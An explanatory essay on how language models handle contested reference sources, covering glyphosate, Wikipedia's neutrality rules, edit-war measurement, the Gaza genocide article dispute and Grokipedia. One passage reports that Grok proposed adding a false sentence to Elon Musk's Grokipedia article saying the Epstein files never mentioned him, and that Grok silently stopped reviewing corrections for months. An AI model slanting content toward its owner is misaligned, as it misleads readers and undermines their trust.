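# How language models should answer when their reference sources are contested

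## Background: reference works, neutrality rules and how models use them

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their information from text that people wrote, and reference works are a valuable part of that text. Volunteers write Wikipedia, the best-known reference work, and almost anyone can edit it. On some subjects, its editors have disagreed for years about what an article should contain. A model that relies on such an article adopts one side's wording or a compromise, usually with no sign that the wording was disputed. A *contested source* is a reference text whose content or framing is openly disputed among its editors, by its readers or in rival works.

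### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The American company Monsanto began selling it in 1974 as Roundup, and farmers now use it all over the world. Wikipedia's glyphosate article reports a scientific consensus that the chemical is not carcinogenic. In a review of the dispute, The Signpost (2025), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, noted that people on the article's discussion page keep asking why.

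An assistant that only repeats the article's sentence about regulators would tell the user that national pesticide regulators agree glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in people who use it as the label directs. Nothing in this answer is false, but the user would not learn that the World Health Organization's cancer agency reached a different classification, or that editors dispute the wording.

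Another assistant, trying to be fair, might answer, "Some experts believe that glyphosate causes cancer, while others believe that it is safe." This tells the reader little, because it leaves out who the experts are and what evidence they have. It also creates false balance, because a reader could reasonably take it to mean that opinion is about evenly divided.

A better answer separates what people agree on from what they dispute, and names the parties:

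> "Regulators in the United States and Europe have concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in humans. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic. Some studies link it to tumours in laboratory animals and to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in farm workers. Others find no link, and scientists disagree about how much the positive findings show. The doubt is mainly about people who handle large amounts at work. There is no good evidence of a risk from ordinary garden use."

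FactCheck.org reviewed the evidence in *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) and found the studies inconsistent, with regulators around the world judging a cancer risk unlikely. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is on the other side, and in 2017 it defended its evaluation against what it called false claims in the media. IARC and the regulators disagree partly because they ask different questions. IARC classifies hazards, meaning substances that can cause cancer at some level of exposure, whereas a regulator must also judge the risk at the exposures people encounter. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) also judged glyphosate itself unlikely to be carcinogenic. EFSA looked at studies of glyphosate alone and allowed that some commercial mixtures containing it might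 behave differently.

Not everyone accepts the regulators' procedure, either. The University of Washington's *Seattle Statement on Glyphosate and Public Health* charges that approval processes for pesticides are weak worldwide and demands that laboratories independent of the industry do the testing. An answer would mislead if it left the regulators out or treated their verdict as beyond challenge.

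What the better answer relies on throughout is *attribution*: saying who holds a claim instead of stating it as fact.

### Wikipedia's three rules

Wikipedia's editors have worked on the same problem for two decades, and three of their rules matter here.

*Neutral point of view* is Wikipedia's rule that articles describe the significant views in reliable sources without taking a side. Larry Sanger, who helped to found Wikipedia, reproduces his January 2002 draft of the rule, under which no article was to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The present policy instead calls for fair and *proportionate* treatment of the significant views. An article on the age of the Earth can now report the scientific age plainly, whereas the old wording would have barred it from indicating who is right.

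Under the *due weight* rule, "proportionate" means that a view gets space and prominence according to its support in reliable sources, not its support among Wikipedia's editors or the general public. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, offered a rough test in 2003. If a majority holds a view, it should be easy to find in standard reference texts. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent adherents. If only an extremely small minority holds it, it does not belong in the encyclopedia, true or not, except perhaps in an article about that view.

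*Verifiability* is the requirement that readers be able to check every statement against a reliable published source. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may not add a fact until a reliable source has published it, even if they are certain it is true. Whoever adds a statement is responsible for citing a source. An older version of the policy was blunter: "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". Where reliable sources disagree, editors should attribute each claim to whoever makes it.

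All three rules depend on a judgement about which sources are reliable. Suppose nine sources support view A on some question and three support view B, so that A deserves about three times the space. If editors then decide that five of the nine are unreliable, the ratio falls to four to three and the article should give the two views nearly equal space, although nobody has learned anything new about the question itself. Editors do not count sources this mechanically, but their judgements of reliability do affect how much space each view gets. Much of the dispute is therefore about sources. The Signpost reported that Sanger's nine proposals for reforming Wikipedia, published in September 2025, included an end to "source blacklists". He objected that editors had ruled out Breitbart and the Epoch Times altogether and rated the New York Post generally unreliable. He also wanted articles to stop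 taking sides on divisive topics, even where one side dominates in academia. Someone who thinks the list of reliable sources is biased will think the same of every article based on it, however carefully editors apply the other rules.

The glyphosate dispute was about one source, a 2000 review by the scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under expected conditions of use. In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who study how companies influence science, argue in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that the emails show Monsanto employees conceived and drafted most of the review. The company denies this. Several Wikipedia editors tried to remove the citation or add a note about the review's origin. Other editors generally reversed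 those changes, arguing that the review had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, that no one had retracted it, and that emails do not refute a study unless later scientific reviews find fault with its methods.

The verifiability policy helps explain why both camps could feel they were following the rules. Under the policy, editors may use "source" to mean the work, its creator, the publication or the publisher, any of which can affect reliability. The review appeared in an academic journal, the type of publication that usually ranks highest in science and medicine, but the policy also treats a creator's apparent conflict of interest as grounds for suspicion, which counted against the review.

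The Signpost's reviewer largely sided with the editors and made two good points. The first is that a strict rule about medical sources also keeps poorly supported scares out of articles on other subjects, such as the painkiller paracetamol. The second is that EFSA had said its experts relied primarily on the original studies and raw data, so even proven ghostwriting would have "no impact on the overall EU assessment". These are good reasons not to delete the regulators' conclusion. They are much weaker reasons to cite the review without noting who drafted it, because the note would have taken only one line and let readers judge for themselves. Even the basic facts need attribution, since Kaurov and Oreskes write that the review's authors disclosed no conflicts of interest, while the reviewer replies that the paper did disclose Monsanto's funding.

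The journal retracted the review in late 2025. The editors could no longer base their argument on the fact that it had not been retracted, but the evidence about glyphosate had not changed.

### Two routes from the page to the answer

A sentence in a reference work can reach a model's answer through training or through retrieval.

A developer trains a model on a very large collection of text while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. Training gives the model a tendency to produce certain statements, and the tendency is generally stronger for statements that the text repeated often. The model does not contain the article as a file that someone could open and correct. *Stored knowledge* is what a model can state from training alone, without retrieved documents.

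*Retrieval* means fetching documents, usually by web search, and giving them to the model before it answers. The system turns the user's question into a search query, gets pages from a search engine, and adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from this input, without any change to its parameters.

The effect of a disputed sentence depends on whether a model gets it through training or retrieval. In training, the model learns from the version that existed when the developer collected the text, and later edits do not reach it unless the developer trains it again or supplies the correction by retrieval. Kaurov and Oreskes found that three English Wikipedia articles cited the review on 1 December 2024, so a model trained on a copy from that day learned from text that included those citations. The review is also widely cited outside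 Wikipedia. By Kaurov and Oreskes's count, it ranks in the top 0.1 per cent of academic work on glyphosate by citations, and government health bodies in the United States and New Zealand continued to cite it without caveat after 2017. A model trained on a corrected encyclopedia may therefore still learn the old claim from other sources.

Retrieval normally fetches the current version of a page, or an older one if the search engine hasn't yet refreshed its copy. An assistant that searches can therefore find a retraction soon after the journal announces it. But during an edit war, in which editors repeatedly undo one another's changes, two users who ask the same question an hour apart may get different answers, each matching the page at the time. Training has a small advantage here because the developer's snapshot will probably miss a sentence that survived for only ten minutes, whereas a search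 during those ten minutes can deliver it to a user.

Neither route reliably gives the model the dispute along with the sentence. The arguments are on the discussion page and in the edit history, and a system that extracts only the body of the article omits both.

### Calibration

An answer also conveys how sure the reader should be. *Calibration* is agreement between the confidence expressed in claims and how often such claims are true. If a model makes 100 claims at 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be true. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident at that level; if 95 are, it is underconfident. In symbols, a calibrated model satisfies

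P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p

for every level p that it uses. "About 80" leaves some room for luck. For 100 independent claims the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so a count of 75 or 86 is unremarkable, while 60 lies five standard deviations out and signals a real fault.

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. If 80 of 100 claims are true, a model that assigns each claim a probability of 80% is calibrated. A model that assigns 100% to the true claims and 0% to the false ones is also calibrated, but its probabilities let readers tell which claims are true.

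Counting true claims requires an answer key. A chemistry handbook can supply the answer for glyphosate's melting point. But to grade the claim "glyphosate causes cancer in humans", the grader must first choose an authority, and IARC's classification supports the claim more than the regulators' assessments do. Grading against Wikipedia would measure agreement with Wikipedia. Many moral questions may never have an answer key that all parties accept.

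Contested claims can make it much harder to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model makes 100 claims at 80% confidence, markers might find 60 true and 10 false, with no agreed answer for the other 30. The number of true claims could then be anywhere from 60 to 90, so nobody can tell whether the model was too confident or too cautious. Leaving out the 30 gives 86% (60 out of 70), but that figure describes only the uncontested claims, where the measurement problem was smallest.

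Attribution partly solves the problem of questions with no agreed answer. A model's statement that "IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015" can be checked even though the underlying question is unsettled. But a model that only reports who holds which view may never address the user's question. Models can also misread a source's wording. IARC's "probably" describes the strength of the evidence, not a numerical probability, so a model that converts it into "a 70% chance" has invented the number.

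### A wrong source, a disputed source and an open question

People often run three situations together under the word "controversial", and they call for different answers.

A source is *wrong* when it contains a claim that the evidence contradicts, even if no one is disputing the claim. For 20 months, until March 2007, Hillary Clinton's Wikipedia biography said she was valedictorian of her college class. She was not, and an editor removed the claim within a day of a news report about it. An assistant that finds such an error should give the correct fact rather than present the error as one of two views.

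A source is *disputed* when people disagree about whether to rely on it or about how it frames its subject. A disputed source may still be sound. In June 2026, Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) described two such papers, whose authors' names appear in the Monsanto documents and which the publisher was still investigating. A model asked about glyphosate should look for evidence that does not depend on those papers, and mention the dispute if its answer relies on them.

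A question is *open* when the available evidence and argument do not settle it. A source on an open question may still be accurate and undisputed, as when an encyclopedia article correctly reports that mathematicians have not proved some conjecture. A source can also be disputed when the question it covers is settled. Sanger and the Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design, have criticised Wikipedia's article on intelligent design for failing to be neutral, though biologists consider it settled that evolution explains the diversity of life.

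Confusing the reliability of a source, the truth of its conclusion and the level of dispute among editors leads to bad inferences. The retraction of the 2000 review that judged glyphosate safe is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. Nor does the regulators' agreement with the review show that it was a sound source, since they could have reached the same verdict without it, as EFSA says it did. How fiercely editors argue is also poor evidence about the state of the science. A few determined people can keep a settled matter in dispute for years, while an article on a question nobody can answer may go unedited for months.

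## How a dispute shapes an encyclopedia article

Anyone who dislikes a change to a Wikipedia article can usually undo it. The wording that a reader or a model finds later depends partly on the evidence and partly on who could still edit and who had the patience to keep arguing.

### From an edit to a settled wording

A dispute usually starts when one editor changes the text and another *reverts* the change, restoring the earlier version. Wikipedia saves every version, so a revert takes seconds. If neither gives way, an edit war begins. Wikipedia's rules forbid edit wars, and since 2004 an editor who reverts the same page more than three times in a day risks a block. The limit reportedly halved the number of reverts, but a large enough group can continue an edit war without any one editor exceeding it. The longest sequence of reverts reported in *Dynamics of Edit War Sequences in Wikipedia*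 (Anamika Chhabra and colleagues, 2020) dates from 2008, when 20 editors made 105 reverts to the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's first president.

Editors should take a disagreement to the article's *talk page*, where changes are discussed, instead of reverting each other's edits. If they keep reverting, an administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) can *protect* the article. Under extended confirmed protection, only people whose accounts are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits can change the text. Under full protection, only administrators can. In both cases, the administrator usually protects whatever version is on the page at the time, which may be the work of whoever reverted last.

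Editors who still disagree can ask for outside help. One option is the dispute resolution noticeboard, but it rarely resolves disputes. Of 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, 237 succeeded, 149 failed and 2,134 ended without a result. Editors can also open a *request for comment*, which invites uninvolved editors to give their views, normally for 30 days. Another editor then judges what the participants agreed on. Some requests go stale because no experienced editor takes an interest, or because so many people comment that nobody wants to sum up the discussion.

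The wording that survives is often a compromise. Editors fought for more than a year over whether to call a Polish city Gdańsk or Danzig. Then 80 editors cast 657 votes in two weeks and chose Danzig for the years 1793 to 1945 and Gdańsk for the modern city. In 2022, editors who disagreed about the definition of a recession agreed to explain that definitions vary. After an Israeli raid in Gaza in June 2024, rival editors wrote separate articles about a "rescue operation" and a "massacre", and later merged them under the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre". Of these articles, only the one on recessions includes a direct statement that people disagree about the term.

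A reader can use an article's revision history and talk page to find the versions that editors rejected. Editors may also have put a *dispute tag* at the top, a banner warning that the article's neutrality or accuracy is in question. A model that receives only the article's text gets the city's name in 1900, Danzig, but no record that editors once voted on the name.

### Measuring an edit war

A simple count of reverts mixes real disagreements with vandalism, which editors also remove by reverting. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, separated the two using the edit history alone, so that their method would work in any language. They looked for versions identical to an earlier one, which show that someone had undone the edits in between. They then kept only *mutual reverts*, where each of two editors has reverted the other. Their measure of controversy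 is

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, and Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made. The smaller number is the weight of the pair, so a vandal with two edits adds almost nothing, however experienced the opponent. E is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts. The sum leaves out the pair with the highest weight, so a feud between two people scores zero.

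Suppose four editors have fought over an article about a bridge:

| Pair who reverted each other | Their edits to the article | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 200 and 120 | 120 (left out as the highest) |
| Ana and Chloe | 200 and 40 | 40 |
| Ben and Chloe | 120 and 40 | 40 |
| Ana and Dan | 200 and 3 | 3 |

The score is M = 4 × (40 + 40 + 3) = 332. Now suppose Farah, who has made 150 edits, exchanges reverts with Ana, Ben and Chloe. This adds pairs with weights of 150, 120 and 40. Ana and Farah are now the highest-weighted pair, so the formula excludes their pair instead of Ana and Ben's. Adding one more experienced editor therefore raises the score more than fivefold, to M = 5 × (120 + 40 + 40 + 3 + 120 + 40) = 1,815.

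Yasseri and colleagues treated articles that scored above about 1,000 as controversial, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with human judgements. Those judgements were fairly consistent. When four people sorted 60 articles into peaceful and controversial, all four agreed on 49. In a January 2010 copy of the English Wikipedia, about 12,000 of 3.2 million articles (less than 0.5%) passed the threshold, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

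To see how these wars end, the researchers followed M as edits accumulated. In some articles, such as the one on the Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad, it rose steeply and then levelled off, which they took as a sign of consensus. In others, such as the article on Iran, wars alternated with periods of peace. For 44 articles on settled subjects that outside events were unlikely to disturb, a new war began after about 1,300 edits on average. In a third group, which included "Anarchism" and "Barack Obama", M kept climbing and editors never reached even a temporary consensus.

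The researchers give the share of each outcome at each level of M, not one overall percentage. Most controversial articles either reached consensus or remained in conflict, and few alternated between war and peace. Many edit wars ended in consensus, but fewer did as M grew, and almost none did among the fiercest, with scores of one million or more. These figures are more than 15 years old, and Wikipedia has since tightened its controls on the most contested topics.

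Agreement in this sense only means that editors stopped reverting one another. Yasseri and colleagues read talk pages and concluded that "debates rarely conclude on the basis of merit". Debates typically ended because someone from outside intervened, one side became exhausted, or one group clearly outnumbered the other. Although this was an impression and not a count, it is a good reason not to assume that a sentence is stable because it had the better argument behind it.

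### The "Gaza genocide" article

An editor created this Wikipedia article in December 2023 under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Within a week an administrator put it under extended confirmed protection, as is usual for articles on the Arab–Israeli conflict. In July 2024, after about two months of debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". The Israeli news site Ynet, in *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide*, criticised the discussion as biased against Israel. It also reported that the main argument for the new title was broad agreement among academics, and that supporters had cited Holocaust historians, genocide scholars and legal experts.

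By autumn 2025 the article's opening described, in the encyclopedia's own voice, Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza. On 28 October, after further disputes, the administrator ScottishFinnishRadish fully protected the article. The notice on the page stated that protection was "not an endorsement of the current version" (Israel National News, 2025).

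Jimmy Wales joined the talk page on 2 November. Several news outlets reported that he had locked the article, but Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025), in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame*, pointed out that the lock came first and that Wales no longer had an administrator's powers. Writing in a personal capacity, he objected that the article broke the neutrality rule by stating a "highly contested" claim as fact. According to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias*, he suggested an opening saying that "multiple governments, NGOs, and legal bodies" had "described or rejected" the characterisation of Israel's actions as genocide.

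Many editors disagreed. One replied that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion and numerous formal requests for comment. According to a draft article for The Signpost, another asked why Wikipedia should give largely impartial UN experts and human rights scholars the same weight as "obviously partisan" governments and commentators. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." He said that governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue and Wikipedia should not take sides. (Wales later warned that the draft might misrepresent his views.) In December, the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), an American Muslim civil rights group, and 42 other organisations sided with the editors in a letter. They accused Wales and Sanger, who had also criticised the article, of ignoring a "broad consensus among genocide scholars", human rights organisations and UN experts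 (CAIR, 2025).

Both sides appealed to neutrality, but they disagreed about whose dissent should affect the wording. The editors who defended the text thought due weight depended mainly on scholarship and expert investigations. They saw a government accused of genocide as a party to the dispute, whose denial the article should report. Wales thought opposition from major governments and others was enough to show that the claim was contested and so needed attribution.

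They were also arguing about a word with more than one meaning. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, but some scholars use broader definitions. The International Court of Justice has not decided South Africa's genocide case against Israel. A reader could therefore mistake the opening sentence for a court's verdict, when it rests on the conclusions of scholars, a UN commission and human rights groups. But Wales's alternative, "described or rejected," was too vague because it left out who took which position and where most of the relevant experts stand. The "some experts believe" answer about glyphosate has the same weakness. Naming the main bodies on each side and noting that the court had not ruled would have met his objection and kept the information the editors wanted.

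In late 2026 the article's opening sentence, which Wales had mainly complained about, still described an intentional and systematic destruction without attribution. The first paragraph now said that UN bodies, scholars and others had recognised the genocide "in either a legal or scholarly sense", a qualification missing from the version Gizmodo quoted a year earlier. Further down, the introduction reported Israel's denial and said that scholars increasingly agreed it was genocide, although some academics and countries did not. A search tool that passes only the opening sentence to a model leaves out the qualification, the denial and the academic dissent.

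### Whether conflict improves articles

Reasonable evidence suggests that disagreement helps. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, 2018) compared articles on American politics in Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica by counting phrases typical of Democratic or Republican politicians. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but the gap was smaller where Wikipedia's article had more revisions. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, so the two encyclopedias hardly differed in bias per word. The method detects political vocabulary, so it can't show whether the articles became more accurate.

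Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, estimated each Wikipedia editor's politics from how much the person contributed to articles on conservative and liberal topics. Groups with a balance of committed editors from both sides produced better articles than politically uniform groups, and their talk-page debates were longer and more focused on substance. The result held for articles on politics, social issues and science, and was clearest for politics. The political mix may not have caused the higher quality, since an important subject may attract both a wider range of editors and more careful work.

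A month of open argument on the Italian Wikipedia corrected errors that had lasted for years. The article on the "train of shame", which dated from 2007, described an incident in Bologna in 1947, when communist militants supposedly kept a train of Italian refugees from making a planned stop. It included three photographs of other things, including a Holocaust train. In October 2025 a left-leaning fact-checking group, Nicoletta Bourbaki, reported that it had found no trace of such protests in police archives or in local newspapers from the month of the incident. Bri and colleagues describe how editors then removed the photographs, argued over a group member's proposal to delete the article, decided to keep it and began rewriting it. Some accused the group of pushing its own politics.

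Wikipedia's rules for securing balance sometimes help one side win a dispute. O'Connor and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,414 editor profiles and found that the camps whose views survived were more likely to cite Wikipedia's policies, show disrespect, get opponents banned and control which references an article used. A small group may also write most of the discussion. Elijah Mayfield and Alan Black (2019) found that 1,218 of the more than 160,000 people who had joined debates about deleting articles wrote over half of the comments, and that the first opinion posted helped to predict the result.

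Persistence can also produce false balance. Researchers who studied the French article on the Shroud of Turin, a cloth that some Christians believe wrapped the body of Jesus, concluded that determined religious editors could supply arguments in the shroud's defence endlessly.

The favourable studies report averages over many articles, while the unfavourable ones show how an individual dispute can go wrong. Conflict seems to improve articles most when both sides have enough committed editors and those editors argue about sources. A long edit history does not guarantee either condition.

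### Coordinated editing and complaints of bias

The benefits of a mixed group also depend on editors acting independently, and on some topics they have not. In 2008, The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian publication, released leaked emails that appeared to show a pro-Israel media watchdog planning to have sympathetic editors hide their interest in the conflict until they became administrators. At least five editors were banned. In 2024, Jewish Insider reported that a group from the coalition Tech for Palestine had coordinated changes on Discord, and estimated that the group had made 260 edits across 114 articles. This is a tiny number for an encyclopedia of about seven million articles, but a change to an article's opening sentence can matter more than its size suggests.

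In January 2025 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that rules on misconduct, barred eight editors from articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Six had edited on the pro-Palestinian side and two on the pro-Israeli side. The committee punished them for their behaviour, not their views, and it does not rule on what articles should say. In October 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complained in *Damage Done* that nobody had reviewed the banned editors' work. A ban leaves an editor's sentences in place unless someone else changes them, so the complaint has some force whichever side those editors were on. But the ADL is itself a party to the dispute. Wikipedia's editors had rated it generally unreliable on the conflict in 2024, and it called that decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it.

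Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), published a month later, makes the opposite complaint. It describes twenty years of attacks on the encyclopedia, including pressure from the ADL and members of the US Congress. Tech for Palestine is also an interested party, given the earlier reports about its own editing.

American conservatives complain more broadly that Wikipedia leans left on politics. Elon Musk started a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, partly in response, while Sanger tried to recruit dissenters inside Wikipedia. Editors banned Sanger in June 2026. The technology news site 404 Media reported that the problem was his invitation to 91,000 followers on X to influence the debate about his project to add perspectives, mostly right-leaning ones, rather than the project itself. Wikipedia calls this *canvassing*, and its Arbitration Committee had punished pro-Palestinian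 editors for the same offence in December 2024.

Complaints from opposite sides are weak evidence that an encyclopedia is balanced, though people sometimes treat them as proof. Each side may have found real faults in different articles, and committed partisans may object even to a fair article. Complaints are more useful when they identify particular sentences and sources that someone else can check.

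### Signals that a model could read

Most of what the article text leaves out is public, and software could supply it to a model. A system could calculate M from the revision history, but M almost never falls, so an article whose editors settled their dispute in 2009 keeps its high score. Recent growth in M is therefore a better sign of a current dispute than the total. M also describes the whole article, so to find the contested sentence, the system would have to compare versions and look for words that editors kept removing and restoring.

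An article's protection status is easy to check, but its meaning varies. Extended confirmed protection is weak evidence of a dispute over an individual article on the Arab–Israeli conflict, because administrators apply it across the topic. Full protection is a stronger sign of a current dispute, but it often lasts only days, so a system that checks the page a week later also needs the log of past protections.

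Dispute tags are the most explicit sign that an article is contested, but their absence means little. Yasseri and colleagues noted that heavily disputed articles such as those on Gdańsk and euthanasia had no tag. Tag counts across many articles are still informative. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (2013) describes an index that scored each country by the number of tagged articles linking to its page. The index correlated at −0.78 with a World Bank measure of political stability, so less stable countries tended to score higher.

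Comparing an encyclopedia's language editions can reveal a disagreement that looks settled in any one of them. In December 2017, the English and Hebrew articles said that Jerusalem was Israel's capital, while the Arabic article said that Israel claimed it as its capital but that it lay in occupied Palestine. In 2021, the Hebrew edition changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of its article on the West Bank. A model that compared such articles could identify which claims needed attribution. The comparison works less well for disputes that matter mainly to one community. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) lists two football clubs, Club América and Athletic Bilbao, among the ten most controversial articles in the Spanish edition, and editors elsewhere may have had little reason to fight over either.

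## Two encyclopedias that disagree: Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI opened Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its model Grok. The site has no edit wars because a single language model decides every change. Many subjects now have English articles in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, and an assistant that searches the web may find either one.

### How Grokipedia is made

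Musk explained the method on a podcast a few days after the launch. According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, he had asked xAI to have Grok review the top one million Wikipedia articles, fix or delete mistakes, and add context from the rest of the internet. Grokipedia's articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok" and the number of weeks since the check. By mid-January 2026 the site had more than six million articles.

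Readers cannot edit Grokipedia articles directly. They highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form, and Grok approves or rejects it. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) studied the public record of these decisions and found that Grok answered half of all suggestions within about three minutes in the first few months.

Grok also suggests changes to its own articles, and Columbia Journalism Review reported in early 2026 that it was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions. On 31 January, a day after the release of a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding a sentence to Musk's article saying that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times. Only Grok could reject a suggestion on Grokipedia, whereas any Wikipedia editor who had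 read the files could have reverted such a sentence.

Grokipedia avoids one weakness of crowd editing, which is that persistent editors can win disputes by wearing out their opponents. But a few people can still dominate the suggestions. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 users made 42.6% of the human suggestions they counted, and some suggestions were attempts to slant an article. Grokipedia also lacks editors with opposing views who might challenge a slanted sentence, as they might on Wikipedia. When Grok checks an article, it may well repeat the mistakes it made when writing it.

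In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes reporting errors in the Grokipedia article about her and waiting about two weeks for a correction. She points out that on Wikipedia she could have argued her case with human editors and appealed. Grokipedia also has no talk pages or mutual reverts, so a system can't apply to it the measure of controversy that Yasseri and colleagues built for Wikipedia.

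### Five months without corrections

On 24 April 2026 Grok stopped accepting or rejecting suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson at first wondered whether it was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested adding the uncontroversial fact that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June. Other users had already suggested this, and nobody had received an answer. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

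The record of earlier decisions was faulty too. After an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted were listed as rejected, because the software could no longer find the passages they referred to. Nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales were listed this way, although the article seemed to include them.

xAI did not reply when The Verge asked about the halt, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. In late September Grok began to recheck articles and decide on suggestions again, as the Turkish magazine CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported. A new version followed by 1 October, with a redesigned page for live edits, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

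The halt in updates meant that assistants citing Grokipedia lost the main advantage of retrieval, which is current information. A user who asked in July whether SpaceX was a public company could have received an out-of-date answer citing a page fetched that minute. Obscure Wikipedia articles also go out of date, but on Grokipedia even the most popular articles stopped changing. An assistant can partly guard against this by looking at when Grok last checked an article and at the date of the newest source the article cites. For five months, people whose Grokipedia biographies contained errors could not get them corrected there, even if assistants were repeating them.

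### How much of the text is the same

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia in its first days and compared it with Wikipedia. They cut each article into short overlapping passages and used a program to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They scored how closely the passages in one encyclopedia matched those in the other, with 1 as a perfect match.

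On Grokipedia, 56% of articles carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia. Their similarity to Wikipedia averaged 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the other articles. Some articles without the notice were also copies. The one on the Mejia power station in India, for example, repeats Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996". Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that the method can miss changes in meaning, because changing a single word can reverse a judgement and barely affect the score.

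Grok rewrote disputed subjects most heavily. The average similarity score was 0.73 for 2,056 articles on topics Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, compared with 0.82 elsewhere. A later study of nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles found that many of the Grokipedia versions closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial group differed in style, sources and political leaning, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026).

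Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the sources that the two encyclopedias cite, using the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to frequently discussed sources:

| Rating by Wikipedia's editors | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

A critic of Wikipedia could fairly object that this test judges Grokipedia by a list the critic rejects, so the researchers repeated it with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. The lowest-scoring sites made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. They included the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Grokipedia cited 42 times and Wikipedia never cited. Neither the list nor the scores cover most of the sources the encyclopedias cite.

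One of their results favours Grokipedia. Its 100 most-cited websites included 19 academic ones, against two for Wikipedia. (Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to Wikipedia, but did this research independently.)

### Which way the articles lean

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on six subjects that divide Americans: abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A program trained on newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both works scored left of centre, but Grokipedia's were further right on all six subjects. The two works gave left-leaning sentences similar prominence, but Grokipedia tended to put right-leaning ones nearer the top.

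Six pairs of articles are too few to characterise either encyclopedia, and the program sometimes wrongly marked reporting as slant. It marked as right-leaning a Wikipedia sentence saying that the philosopher Michael Huemer thinks gun control may be morally wrong, even though the sentence attributed the view to him, as Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires. It marked as left-leaning a Grokipedia sentence that gave the number of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School and mentioned the calls for federal action that followed.

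*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used a much larger sample of 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from many countries. Four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rated each article on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does. To see which views each encyclopedia favoured, the researchers used political scientists' ratings of the politicians' parties, so the models didn't have to judge ideology.

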